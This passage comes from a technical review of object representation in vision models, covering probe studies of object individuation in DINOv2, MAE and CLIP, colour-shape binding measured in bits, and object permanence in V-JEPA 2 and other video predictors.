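| MAE | 0.621 | 0.812 | 0.177 | 0.617 |
| CLIP | 0.627 | 0.779 | 0.209 | 0.511 |
| SigLIP | 0.550 | 0.737 | 0.154 | 0.445 |
| Category labels | 0.596 | 0.648 | 0.252 | 0.233 |

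The grouping score ignores the background, which the method breaks into many pieces. Grouping by requests therefore separates repeated objects well but does not produce complete outlines. In the model trained on category labels, by contrast, individuation is weak in the selected head, and grouping by requests gives no gain.

### Whether identical objects merge in late layers

Li and colleagues found that their probe separated two identical cars in the middle layers of DINOv2-Large but merged them near the top. This seems to conflict with the result from DINOv2-Base, where the head in layer 10 of 12 kept identical zebras apart. Model size probably does not explain the conflict, because Sabri and colleagues used their selection rule on DINOv2-Large and found a head in layer 22 of 24 whose requests distinguished body parts of different people with an AUC of 0.955.

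More likely, the two methods detect different information in the same layers. The probe was trained on photographs in which very few pairs required it to tell apart objects of the same category. If category is easy to read in late layers, a probe that relies on it will do well on such photographs and still treat the cars as one object. The selected heads use position instead. Li and colleagues found that a patch's exact coordinates become harder to recover in late layers, but a rough position is enough to separate objects several patches apart.

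Singal's results also suggest that late layers keep some information about individual objects. In DINOv2, the probe's extra errors on different objects of the same category fell from 13.5 points in the middle of the network to 4.0 at the end. Singal tested only four layers and treats the pattern as exploratory. This drop could also occur because the probe gets worse at rejecting all pairs of different objects.

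Late layers therefore seem to keep the distinction in a form some heads can use, even though whole tokens come to resemble other tokens of their category. Researchers could confirm this by training a quadratic probe only on matched pairs from one category, then applying it to the identical cars in every layer.

### Whether MAE lacks the signal

The results for MAE range from near chance to the best of any model.

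| Test | MAE | Other models | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: all kinds of patch pair | 76.3% | DINOv2 90.2% | 72.6% |
| Singal: equal numbers of same and different pairs | AUC 0.54 | CLIP 0.85 | 0.5 |
| Adeli and colleagues: matched distances | 80.7% | DINOv2 89.0%, DINO 76.5% | 50% |
| Tartaglini and Lepori: identical blobs | 99.0% | DINOv2 98.7% | 50.1% |
| Sabri and colleagues: matched category and position | AUC 0.812 | DINOv2 0.795 | 0.5 |

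MAE does well when category doesn't help, but poorly in the original test, where category is a strong cue. This suggests that category is hard to read from its tokens, but that they still contain information about individual objects. *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder* (2025) found that MAE learns to cluster patches by visual pattern from early in training. Such clusters would separate differently patterned parts of one object, which would lower MAE's score on ordinary photographs.

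Singal's score of 0.54 comes from one layer and one kind of probe. Patches of the same object are usually closer together than patches of different objects, and MAE's tokens contain position, so a probe should score higher than this even without any object representation. The probe may therefore have missed information in the tokens.

In MAE, the head that best separates individuals is in the last layer. Comparing whole tokens largely misses this information, with a grouping score of 0.177 compared with 0.617 for requests. Lin and colleagues found that MAE's last layer also responds to noise with a strong pattern, which could make object information harder to detect with a similarity measure. Both studies with low scores used the large version of MAE, while the other three used the smaller base version, and the effect of this difference hasn't been tested.

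MAE is no longer good evidence that a model does not learn to separate objects by filling in hidden patches, although its earlier low score was a main reason to think so. On the matched pairs, MAE, DINOv2 and DINOv3, which all learn partly or entirely by predicting hidden patches, scored about 0.8. DINO, which does not, scored 0.627. This fits the balloon example from Greff and colleagues, in which the visible part of an object helps to predict the hidden part. The training objective still seems to matter, but CLIP reached 0.779 without predicting hidden patches, and the models learned from different images.

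### What remains after the controls

The built-in view predicts that a same-object signal is mostly nearness and similar texture. This may be largely true of the original probe's accuracy, since category and nearness alone can score so highly. But neither nearness nor similarity explains how selected heads distinguish two objects of one category at matched positions, or two identical zebras. An untrained network scored only 0.52 to 0.54 on the matched pairs, so the ability comes from training. It appears in models trained with several objectives, as the convergence view predicts, but its strength varies widely between them.

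The remaining signal is mainly a position code shared by patches of the same object. The heads that follow outlines could help produce this code by indicating where one object ends and the next begins. These heads are mostly in early layers, while the heads with the clearest position code in DINOv2, DINOv3 and MAE are in late layers. Removing the outline heads and measuring the code again would test whether they contribute to it.

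A shared position can separate two identical zebras within one image, but it cannot by itself show which zebra is which in a later image, because their positions change as they move.

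## Whether colours and shapes are tied to the right object

A model can group the patches of a circle correctly but fail to link the circle to its colour when it combines information from the whole image. Huang and colleagues measure binding between features, rather than between patches, as the amount of information a representation contains about which features occur together in one object.

### Binding measured in bits

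The feature code *F* is a list of zeros and ones that records which colours and shapes are present anywhere in the scene. The object code *O* does the same for every possible object, such as "red square". *Z* is the model's representation of the scene. Entropy, written *H*, measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. Binding information is the amount by which knowing *Z* reduces uncertainty about the objects:

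*I*(*O*; *Z*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *Z*)

Some of this information concerns only the features. For example, knowing that nothing in the scene is green rules out every green object. To remove this part, Huang and colleagues calculate what *Z* adds for someone who already knows *F*. The object code determines the feature code, so *O* and *F* together contain no more information than *O* alone. The chain rule for information then gives the result in two lines:

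*I*(*O*; *Z*) = *I*(*O*, *F*; *Z*) = *I*(*F*; *Z*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *F*)

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *F*) = *I*(*O*; *Z*) − *I*(*F*; *Z*)

Suppose there are two equally likely scenes, a red square with a blue circle and a blue square with a red circle. Both contain the same four features, so *F* never varies and *I*(*F*; *Z*) is zero. The object code has one bit of uncertainty. A representation that distinguishes the scenes therefore holds one bit of binding information. The summed code from the superposition catastrophe is (1, 1, 1, 1) for both scenes, so it holds no binding information.

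### A lower bound from a probe

Nobody can calculate *H*(*O* | *Z*) directly for a large network, so Huang and colleagues train a probe to assign a probability to each possible object code. The probe's loss is the average of −log<sub>2</sub> *q*, where *q* is the probability the probe gave to the true code. This loss equals *H*(*O* | *Z*) plus a non-negative penalty for wrong probabilities. Apart from sampling error, *H*(*O*) minus the loss is therefore a lower bound on the binding information.

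In the two-scene example, suppose *Z* identifies the scene perfectly but the probe gives the true scene a probability of 80%. The loss is 0.32 bits, so the estimate is 0.68 bits, although the true value is 1 bit.

The version that removes feature information has no such guarantee. Researchers also estimate *I*(*F*; *Z*) with a probe, and if that probe is weak, they subtract too little and overstate the binding.

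There are far too many object codes for a probe to list, so it predicts one object at a time and receives the true answers for the earlier objects. Its losses on each object add up to the loss for the whole code. When Huang and colleagues withheld the earlier answers from a quadratic probe, its loss rose from 22.0 to 27.3 bits.

### Eighteen objects out of 64

The main experiment used eight colours and eight shapes, which make 64 possible objects. For each image, a program picked six colours and six shapes, then chose 18 of their 36 pairings so that every picked colour and shape appeared. It placed these objects at random without overlap. In the test set, the object code has 39.9 bits of uncertainty, and the feature code accounts for 7.0 of them.

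Huang and colleagues trained probes on DINOv2-Large with 39,200 images and tested them on 9,800. For the patch tokens, they used an attention probe. It scores each token against a learned query, takes an average of the tokens weighted by those scores, and applies a quadratic readout to the average.

| Representation | Probe | Binding information | Share of the total | Share beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
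| Summary token | Linear | 5.7 bits | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 17.9 bits | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary token | Four-layer network | 19.4 bits | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patch tokens | Attention | 36.8 bits | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The features themselves were about equally easy to read from both representations. The best feature probes left 1.3 bits of uncertainty with the summary token and 1.2 bits with the patch tokens. The large gap in the table therefore comes from information about how the features combine.

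Huang and colleagues conclude that the summary token encodes less than half of the binding information. Since 48.5% is a lower bound, this conclusion assumes that the four-layer network found nearly all the information the token encodes. They justify the assumption by noting that neural networks can in principle approximate almost any function, but this does not guarantee that a particular trained probe comes close. They also conclude that most of the information is quadratic in form, because the much smaller quadratic probe did almost as well, but this depends on the same assumption.

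They also built a quadratic probe with one reusable matrix for each colour and one for each shape. The probe for a red square combined the "red" and "square" matrices. This design had a sixth as many parameters as the ordinary quadratic probe, but its loss was only 2.4 bits higher. The codes for different red objects therefore have much in common, as Greff and colleagues require of a good object representation.

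### Counting features without pairing them

A probe can appear to detect binding when it uses only the number of objects with each feature. Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) tested for this in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*. Each image contained one target, a circle or upright triangle in one of three colours, among 10 to 50 other objects. Some of these shared the target's colour and some its shape. The probe had to predict the target's colour and shape.

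A probe on the average of SigLIP's patch tokens was right for 45% to 66% of images, depending on how crowded they were, compared with 17% for guessing. The researchers then swapped features between the target and other objects, which changed the correct answer but kept the total number of each colour and shape the same. The probe classified both the original and the edited image correctly in only 3.5% of pairs, and a probe on the summary vector did so in 3.2%, compared with 2.8% for guessing. The probes had apparently relied on these totals. Accuracy for the averaged tokens rose by 28 percentage points when the number of decoys with the target's shape went from one to three.

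This is also a problem for Huang and colleagues' measure, because *F* records whether anything is red but not how many things are. By a rough calculation, a representation containing only the number of objects of each colour and of each shape would hold about 20 of the 32.9 bits that remain in their images once *F* is known. The summary token held 13.9 of those bits, so this figure alone does not prove that the token links any colour to any shape. The linear probe's poor score is some evidence against the counting explanation, since counts stored in a simple form would have helped that probe too. The patch tokens held 31.0 bits, too many to come from counts alone. A stricter measure would condition on the counts instead of on *F*.

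### Whether location does the binding

The 92.2% for the patch tokens may have a simpler explanation. A patch on the blue circle contains blue pixels and often part of a round outline, so its token can hold both features just because they are in the same place. The attention probe only has to select that token, and Huang and colleagues report that the probe's highest attention score almost always fell on the object in question.

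The results of Michalkiewicz and colleagues fit this explanation. On the same image pairs where the averaged tokens failed, a probe that learned where to attend scored 93.5%, and one that received the target's location scored 99.3%. They also asked pairs of questions about photographs, such as what colour the upper animal is and what colour the lower one is. Probes on whole-image vectors answered both questions correctly about 4% of the time. A probe that used the question to choose patches did so 17% of the time, and one given the object's location did so 33% of the time. The last score is low partly because the colour labels in this dataset are unreliable.

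The pixels already determine every object in the scene, so the amount of binding information in a layer cannot show what the network contributes. Huang and colleagues prove that no layer can hold more of this information than the layer before it, so training can only preserve it or make it easier to read.

Huang and colleagues did not run two controls that would measure that contribution. One trains the same attention probe on raw pixel patches, and the other trains it on tokens from a DINOv2 network with random weights. If either scored close to 92.2%, the result would reflect little more than features being in the same place. If both scored much lower, the trained network must have done some useful processing, such as gathering a circle's outline from several patches into one token.

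The closest available comparison uses a single vector per image. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) trained linear probes on rendered scenes of two animals that differed in colour and species. They counted a scene as correct only if both true pairings of colour and species scored higher than every other pairing. The probes got 71% of scenes right with an untrained image encoder, 79% with DINOv2, and either 88% or 96% with CLIP, depending on the analysis. Much of the accuracy on two-object scenes is possible without training the encoder, so the score for 18 objects should also be compared with that of an untrained encoder.

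A harder test would separate the features of each object in space, for instance with long bars coloured at one end and patterned at the other. No single patch would contain both features, so a model would have to link distant patches, perhaps through the shared attention addresses that Sabri and colleagues found.

### Occlusion and differences between models

For their other comparisons, Huang and colleagues used the summary token joined to the average of the patch tokens, and measured the share of binding information beyond features. They rendered CLEVR scenes with the camera at five heights, because objects hide one another more when the camera is low. For DINOv2, the share fell as the camera was lowered, from 58.7% at the highest position to 55.4%, 53.3%, 51.1% and 45.0%. Some of this decline may come from the images themselves, because an object in the most crowded views can be almost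 completely covered, leaving little information about it in the pixels for any model to use.

They also compared DINOv2 with CLIP at two image sizes. Visual Genome is a collection of photographs with labelled objects and attributes.

| Dataset | DINOv2-Large | CLIP, 224 pixels | CLIP, 336 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven colours and seven shapes | 41.8% | 47.7% | 56.4% |
| CLEVR | 61.0% | 68.1% | 68.5% |
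| Visual Genome, colours | 41.8% | 45.8% | 46.4% |
| Visual Genome, common attributes | 47.0% | 39.9% | 45.6% |

CLIP did better on three of the four datasets, but DINOv2 was clearly better in Li and colleagues' test of whether patches share an object. So a model that is better at grouping patches is not always better at linking features in its whole-image vectors.

*Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (Chung and Kim, 2026) found the opposite ranking when colour was irrelevant. The task was to match an image to another with the same shapes in the same positions but entirely different colours, using only the similarity of whole-image vectors. DINOv2 models scored 20% to 30%, while CLIP models scored about 13%, near chance. The ranking may have reversed because the captions CLIP trains on often name colours, whereas DINO's training recolours the crops, which encourages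 the network to ignore exact colour.

*The Binding Problem in Vision Models*, an earlier paper by Huang, Li and colleagues at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, proposed a geometric binding score that uses the principal angles between the subspaces representing different concepts. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already chosen.

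Angles alone cannot show that colours and shapes are bound to the right object. The colour units are at right angles to the shape units both in the four-unit code from the superposition catastrophe and in a code that gives each object its own copy of those units, but only the second code preserves which colour goes with which shape. The workshop paper therefore checks the score against probes. It also introduces pairs of images that contain the same features in different combinations, so that a list of features is not enough to succeed.

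Chung and Kim give another reason for caution about geometry, though they did not test principal angles. Across 26 models, measures of how evenly the vectors spread through space correlated at only 0.02 to 0.11 with success on the matching task.

### Pairings absent from training

Huang and colleagues kept certain sets of colours and shapes out of training, but every individual pairing could still appear. They mention tests on unfamiliar combinations, such as blue penguins, in an abstract on the conference website, but the full paper reports none. Uselis and colleagues tested unfamiliar pairings after working out how CLIP and DINOv2 combine objects in one vector.

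In one study, the vector for a two-object scene was roughly the sum of one vector per object. For CLIP and the animal scenes, such sums explained 75% to 84% of the variation. Replacing one object's vector in the sum with another's also approximated the vector of the altered scene well. In CLEVR scenes whose two objects had different colours and shapes, the edited CLIP vector was closest to the correct real scene almost every time. When the two objects shared a colour or shape, it was closest to the correct scene only 38% of the time.

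A sum of object vectors preserves which colour belongs to which shape only if the vector for a red square is more than "red" plus "square". CLIP's object vectors meet this condition. After the researchers subtracted the colour and species parts, a new probe still recognised the objects in 85% of scenes. In the untrained encoder, the same subtraction lowered the figure from 71% to 66%, so this structure does not depend entirely on training.

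The extra part seems to be specific to each pairing. Uselis and colleagues trained a small network to predict a scene's vector from a list of its objects' features, then tested it on scenes containing only pairings withheld from training. From the predicted CLIP vectors, probes classified individual features correctly 97% of the time but whole objects only 17%. For DINOv2, the scores were 100% and 10%. These models therefore appear to have no simple rule for combining a colour and a shape into an object, which supports the built-in view's prediction about unfamiliar pairings.

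However, transformers can learn such a rule. Uselis and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to match scenes with descriptions of the objects in them. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy on objects not seen in training rose from below chance to nearly perfect when the share used in training increased from 30% to 40%. In the successful models, the representation of an object depended on products of its features, much like the tensor products that Greff and colleagues describe.

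The training made the problem easier in two ways. It included false descriptions that swapped features between objects, so the loss directly penalised binding errors. The scenes were also lists of symbols with markers at the start and end of each object. Versions trained on images of coloured squares with coloured borders gave similar results, so the markers were not essential. The training-objective view explains these results best, since a generic architecture learned to bind features to objects when its task required it.

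### Errors when objects share features

If models lose track of which features belong to which object, they should make more mistakes when objects share features. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested this with four vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. Two came from OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-4V), and the others were Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Gemini Ultra 1.5. These models are now old, so the pattern of errors is more informative than the scores.

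In one task, the models had to detect a green shape among red circles, which requires only colour. They were always right, even with 50 circles. In another, they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, which requires linking colour to shape. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as more were added.

In another task, the models described every object in a scene. Campbell and colleagues counted feature triplets, sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different feature. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features might report a yellow X. Errors increased with the number of triplets, even among scenes with the same number of objects. But the error score also counted omissions and repetitions, which are easy to make when listing similar objects, so wrong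 pairings do not account for the whole increase.

The models were also worst at counting when all the objects were identical. These errors are better described as failures of individuation than of binding, because if every object is a red square, no colour can end up with the wrong shape. Campbell and colleagues, however, attribute them to the binding problem too.

GPT-4V listed all the features correctly in 85% of trials with a single image and in 100% of trials with pairs of objects in separate images. This suggests that interference between objects caused many of its errors, although smaller images with fewer objects are also easier in other ways.

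### Position codes inside a vision-language model

In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) looked for the source of such errors inside Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model with public weights. They gave the model an image of coloured shapes in a grid and a caption that described all but one of them, and the model had to describe the remaining one. At the end of the caption, activity around layer 19 mainly reflected the position of the undescribed object. From about layer 23, it mainly reflected the object's colour and shape. The model seems to locate the object first and then use its position to look up its features.

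To test how a model connects colours to objects, researchers showed it four objects and asked for the colour of a given shape. They calculated the average difference between the attention keys of patches at two grid positions, A and B, then added this difference to the keys at A and subtracted it from those at B. The image was unchanged, but the model now gave the colour of the object at the other position. The swap was 93% to 99% effective in layers 21 to 28, which contain the heads that retrieve features, and much less effective in earlier layers. In layers 21 to 28, then, the model uses position to connect an object to its colour.

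The position code was weaker when objects shared features. Assouel and colleagues averaged layer 18 activity over trials with more distinct objects and the same target position, then inserted the average into the harder trials. The table gives accuracy at naming the missing object.

| Grid | Distinct objects | Objects that share features | Shared features, activity replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
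| 4 by 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

Replacing the position code with a correct one supplied by the researchers recovered about half of the lost accuracy. This shows that a poor position code causes some of the errors, but the researchers do not know why shared features weaken the code. The objects were also in separate cells of a fixed grid, so position always indicated which features belonged together. Tests with overlapping or moving objects would show whether the model can keep features together when position is less reliable.

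## What video predictors keep of a hidden object

A model can use an object's position to keep the object's features together, as Qwen2-VL does, but this is harder when something covers the object and no patch of the image shows it. People expect a covered object to still exist, which psychologists call object permanence. A model with object permanence has to keep some record of the object while none of its pixels are visible, so hiding an object helps to show whether a model represents the object or only the visible region it occupies.

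*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tests V-JEPA, a video transformer without slots. In training, V-JEPA receives a video with large blocks missing. An encoder turns the visible part into tokens, and a second network, the predictor, estimates the tokens of the missing blocks. A slowly updated copy of the encoder produces the correct tokens from the full video, so V-JEPA learns to predict features instead of pixels.

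### Prediction error on impossible videos

IntPhys uses pairs of rendered videos to test intuitive physics by the same method that Piloto and colleagues used for PLATO. In the impossible video of each pair, an object vanishes, appears from nowhere, changes shape, or jumps to another place. Some of these events happen behind a screen.

Garrido and colleagues gave V-JEPA a few frames and compared its prediction for the following frames with the tokens of the frames that actually followed. The surprise at time *t* is the sum of the absolute differences:

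*S*<sub>*t*</sub> = ‖predicted tokens − actual tokens‖<sub>1</sub>

V-JEPA's average surprise was higher for the impossible video in 98% of pairs, whereas untrained copies scored close to 50%. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two large vision-language models did only slightly better than untrained networks. A V-JEPA model with 115 million parameters scored over 85%, and one trained on only 128 hours of video scored over 70% on every property in IntPhys.

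Garrido and colleagues conclude that an understanding of physics can emerge from predicting features. They present this as a challenge to the idea that learners need core knowledge, a built-in system for representing objects and other basic parts of the world. V-JEPA worked without object masks, which PLATO received for every object. But its results were uneven. It scored 66% on GRASP, another collection of rendered videos, and 62% on filmed events in InfLevel. It did not significantly outperform untrained networks on solidity and collisions.

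Comparing matched pairs also makes the task easier. When V-JEPA ranked unmatched videos by their highest surprise, it wrongly ranked a possible video as more surprising than an impossible one in 8.0% of object-permanence comparisons with visible events and 28.1% with hidden events. People's error rates were 18% and 30%. On the harder *IntPhys 2* (2025), most models scored about 50%, while people were nearly perfect.

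A model can score highly on IntPhys without remembering a hidden object for long. V-JEPA often did best with two frames of context, from which it predicted the next 14. If those two frames show a ball about to pass behind a screen, V-JEPA can predict the ball's return directly from frames in which the ball is visible. Garrido and colleagues suggest that V-JEPA may struggle if the ball appears early in the context and is already hidden when the prediction starts, but they leave testing this to further experiments.

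### Physical information in the encoder

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, trained linear probes on the average token at each layer of VideoMAEv2 and V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, to tell possible IntPhys videos from impossible ones. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy was near 50% in the early layers, rose sharply to about 85–95% a third of the way through the encoder, and fell again towards the output. The rise occurred at the same depth for object permanence as for shape and continuity.

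The signal depends on attention between nearby time steps. In the layers where the rise occurred, Joseph and colleagues blocked attention between tokens up to three time steps apart. Accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78.3% to 51.9%, while accuracy at classifying still images fell only from 33.7% to 30.3%.

Joseph and colleagues argue that V-JEPA 2 does not store physics in separate object states. In videos of a single rolling ball, tokens across the frame came to indicate the ball's direction, including tokens far from the ball. With only one ball, a direction code spread across the frame is unambiguous, so several balls moving in different directions would be a stricter test. In CLEVRER, a set of rendered videos with several colliding objects, probes for each object's motion improved at the same depth as in the single-ball videos but scored far lower. Kneifl and colleagues, by contrast, found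 that in video generators a ball's physics was easiest to read at the ball's own location.

Joseph and colleagues also found that the directions used to detect impossible events overlapped with those for motion no more than random directions would. They conclude that the model does not reuse one compact description of motion for both tasks. However, the overlap could also be this low if an earlier layer used motion to detect an impossible event and then stored the result in a different direction.

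Results from other encoder probes suggest caution in comparing training objectives. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) compares V-JEPA, VideoMAE and the video generator LTX-Video. How easily probes could decode physical information depended much more on the benchmark and the type of probe than on a simple ranking of objectives or model sizes.

These probes read an encoder that has received the whole video, including the moment when an object fails to reappear. They show that the encoder registers impossible events, but not that the predictor predicts that a hidden object is still there.

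### A prediction for the hidden region alone

*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested that expectation in V-JEPA 2. Its rendered scenes show a ball moving along a row, with up to four rectangles moving above it. Each scene has one version in which the ball continues and one in which it vanishes. The two versions are identical until the ball vanishes, and afterwards they differ only in the strip where the ball travels.

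They then removed the tokens for this strip, starting at the moment the versions diverge. The encoder processed the remaining tokens, which come from content that both versions share, and the predictor estimated the missing ones. The ball could affect this estimate only through the earlier frames in which it was visible.

To interpret the estimate, Xie and Alanwar also ran both complete versions through the encoder. This gave two sets of reference tokens for the hidden region, one with the ball and one without. They measured the estimate's average distance from each set at the place where the ball should be. The signed distance is

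*e* = (*d*<sub>absent</sub> − *d*<sub>present</sub>) / *D*

where *d*<sub>absent</sub> and *d*<sub>present</sub> are the distances from the two references, and *D* is the distance between the references. A positive value counts as a decision that the ball is present.

In this example, a ball was last visible 0.27 seconds ago. V-JEPA 2 groups frames in pairs, each lasting 0.27 seconds at the frame rate used here, so this is the second prediction after the ball disappears. If the references are 1.00 apart and the estimate is 0.80 from the reference with the ball and 0.77 from the one without it, then *e* = (0.77 − 0.80) / 1.00 = −0.03, and the decision is "absent". The individual distances are invented, but the value of *e* matches the result that Xie and Alanwar report for the Huge version of V-JEPA 2 at this step.

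They repeated the test on 60 scenes with four ball sizes, three numbers of rectangles and five random arrangements. To control for a general tendency to predict a ball, they hid the same region in scenes where no ball had appeared. They also calculated the score a model would get by copying the tokens from the last moment the ball was visible.

### How quickly the ball disappears from the prediction

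The table gives the share of scenes in which the ball counted as present, by time since it was last visible.

| Ball | Prediction | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | V-JEPA 2-Huge | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% |
| Moving | V-JEPA 2-Huge, no ball ever shown | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Moving | Copy of the last view | 98% | 100% | 92% | 58% |
| Stationary | V-JEPA 2-Huge | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% |
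| Stationary | V-JEPA 2-Huge, no ball ever shown | 67% | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| Stationary | Copy of the last view | 92% | 80% | 98% | 98% |

Difficulty in extrapolating the moving ball's path probably doesn't explain why the ball is lost. It moves only 6.4 pixels in 0.27 seconds, less than half the width of a patch, so simply copying its last position gives the right decision.

From 0.53 seconds onwards, the stationary ball counted as present in an average of 41% of scenes for the Huge model, compared with 16% for the Large model and 13% for the Giant model. All three models lost the moving ball within 0.27 seconds, so increasing model size did not solve the problem.

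The loss is less complete than the decisions suggest, and Xie and Alanwar state that "lost" describes the decision, not the information. Between the first two predictions for the moving ball, *e* changed only from +0.014 to −0.030. On another scale, where 0 is the reference without the ball and 1 is the reference with it, the prediction at 0.53 seconds scored 0.43, compared with 0.14 when no ball had ever appeared and 0.87 for the copy. The prediction therefore retained a trace of the ball, but it was still closer to the reference without the ball.

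### What the encoder has and the predictor leaves out

The encoder had no such difficulty in these scenes. A linear probe on its tokens detected a visible ball with 100% accuracy, even when the ball had a radius of four pixels. When a box closed over the ball and moved away, a probe on the box's tokens detected whether it held a ball, with 91–100% accuracy over the remaining 3.5 seconds. The encoder could still attend to earlier frames, so this does not show that it could remember the ball after those frames had left its input.

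In another version of the test, the box opens and the predictor has to estimate what is inside. When Xie and Alanwar applied the encoder's probe to this estimate, it found the ball in 2% of scenes after the box had been closed for 0.53 seconds and in none after longer periods. Yet a new probe trained on the predictor's output distinguished these scenes from the controls with at least 99% accuracy. The output therefore contained information about what had happened, but not in the form the encoder uses for a ball. A system that compares predicted features with encoded ones, as a robot planner might, would usually treat the box as empty.

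The encoder was less reliable with filmed hands. Xie and Alanwar added a coin to an open palm in real videos. Linear probes detected the coin with 75–89% accuracy while the palm was open, but only 56–59% once the hand had closed. Much of the readable information was therefore already missing from the predictor's input.

### Filling in from visible neighbours

Xie and Alanwar also left the ball's strip visible in the last four frames. The ball's reappearance there is strong evidence that it existed throughout the gap, but seeing it raised only the prediction immediately before its return, from 0% to just 15%. The predictor seems to fill in a hidden region mainly from patches that are close in space and time.

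Predictors do this better when part of an object remains visible. *The JEPA Predictor* (2026) tested frozen predictors on partly covered objects in images. At one level of covering, adding the predictor raised accuracy at recognising dog breeds by 26 percentage points for I-JEPA, the image version, and by 18.5 points for V-JEPA 2. The visible part of a dog provides evidence about the rest, but the only evidence about a fully hidden ball is in other frames.

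The main test also differs from V-JEPA 2's training, which hides the same block in every frame and about 90% of the video overall. Xie and Alanwar therefore ran a version in which the ball rolls into a block that is hidden throughout. With the surroundings visible, the ball counted as present for the Huge model in 52% of scenes one step after entry and in at most 30% later. When Xie and Alanwar also hid 90% of the surroundings, it counted as present in 87–95% of scenes from 0.27 to 1.07 seconds, compared with about 2% for the control. The Large and Giant models still lost the ball within 0.27 seconds.

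So the Huge model can use earlier frames to predict a hidden object, at least for about a second. Xie and Alanwar suggest that it relies on nearby visible patches when there are enough of them, and on earlier frames otherwise. They have not shown that this is the cause, and it does not explain why the Giant model fails.

### Predicting pixels and video tokens

Xie and Alanwar adapted the test for two other kinds of predictor. VideoMAE reconstructs missing pixels. Its Large version kept a ball with a 32-pixel radius for about 0.3 seconds but lost smaller balls almost at once. The two Base versions kept almost nothing.

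Cosmos-Predict1-4B represents a video as a sequence of discrete tokens and predicts them in order. To measure its memory, Xie and Alanwar took the log-probability of tokens that show a ball in an opening box and subtracted that of tokens that show an empty box. They then subtracted the same difference calculated for a control scene. A positive result means that the earlier view of the ball entering the box made the ball more likely.

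Cosmos kept a hidden object in place when its container was stationary but failed to update the object's position when the container moved. A moving box scored +20.1 after 1.07 seconds compared with a box that had never held a ball, but −2.7 compared with a scene in which the ball left the frame just as the box closed. The first score therefore apparently reflects that Cosmos predicted a ball somewhere in the scene, not in that box. Against the second, stricter control, a stationary box scored +20.7 after 1.07 seconds and +18.7 after 2.13 seconds.

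### Training the same network to keep the ball

Xie and Alanwar then trained V-JEPA 2's predictor, with the encoder frozen, for 3,000 steps on rendered scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. After this training, the ball counted as present in 100% of scenes when the box opened, even after 2.93 seconds, whether the box was moving or stationary. The rate stayed at 0–2% for boxes that had never held a ball. With backgrounds taken from natural videos, the score was 85–97%.

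The same program generated the training and test scenes, so success on the test scenes is expected. The predictor also learned a rather rigid rule. Even when the last frames of a test showed that the moving ball's strip was empty, it kept predicting the ball in 65–100% of scenes until 1.6 seconds after the ball disappeared.

The same training raised the Huge model's IntPhys score from 84.2% to 93.3%. To find out whether containers caused the gain, Xie and Alanwar trained other predictors on scenes from the same program without having them predict the contents of boxes. In one set of scenes objects moved normally, in another nothing moved, and in a third every object jumped to a random position in each frame. Each set's score is an average over three training runs.

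| Training scenes | IntPhys | Moving ball after 1.07 s | Ball in a closed box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 3% | At most 17% |
| Containers | 93.3% | not reported | 100% |
| Moving objects | 94.3% | 88% | At most 30% |
| Still objects | 93.8% | 18% | At most 30% |
| Jumping objects | 88.7% | 58% | At most 30% |

Predictors trained without containers improved just as much on IntPhys, although they could not reliably keep track of a ball in a box. The predictor trained on still objects scored nearly as well on IntPhys as the one trained on moving objects, but it usually lost track of a moving ball. Even training on objects that jump between positions, and so never persist from one to the next, raised the score by 4.5 points. Much of that gain may come from the predictor becoming more familiar with rendered images.

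The ranking also depended on the scoring rule. When Xie and Alanwar used the lowest surprise over several context lengths, training on still objects no longer had an advantage over training on jumping ones. Their version of this rule gave the original Huge model only 70.0%, far below the published scores for V-JEPA models, so it is a weak basis for criticising IntPhys. But their results show that a higher score does not necessarily mean a better memory for hidden objects. Container training did not improve results on *IntPhys 2*.

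### Masks, data and architecture

Training on natural videos could also extend the memory. Xie and Alanwar continued to train the Large model, including its encoder, with blocks hidden throughout each video. It then kept a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, but still usually lost a stationary one. When they added a few container scenes and masks that began covering a block partway through the video, the stationary ball still counted as present in 100% of scenes after 1.07 seconds. The model now tended to predict that a moving ball would be where it was last visible.

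Garrido and colleagues had found that replacing large hidden blocks with scattered hidden patches lowered V-JEPA's IntPhys score by only about five points. Both findings can be correct, because the choice of mask can change what a model retains about a hidden object without changing its IntPhys score much.

The original V-JEPA 2 loses track of a hidden object in most of these tests, as the built-in view predicts. But the retrained predictor keeps track of one hidden ball with the same architecture and no slots, so slots are not necessary for that task. The original models also count against the convergence view, because training on a large collection of natural videos did not give them reliable object permanence, and the Giant model was no better than the Huge one. Supporters of that view could answer that more training on natural videos did extend the memory for a moving ball.

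The training-objective view fits best if "objective" includes what the masks hide. Changing the masks and data altered what the model kept, although the basic task was still to predict missing features. Xie and Alanwar have not isolated the cause, because their continued training also differed from the original training in other ways, possibly including clip length and the share of the video that was hidden. The container scenes also show that designers can introduce object structure through the data without changing the architecture.

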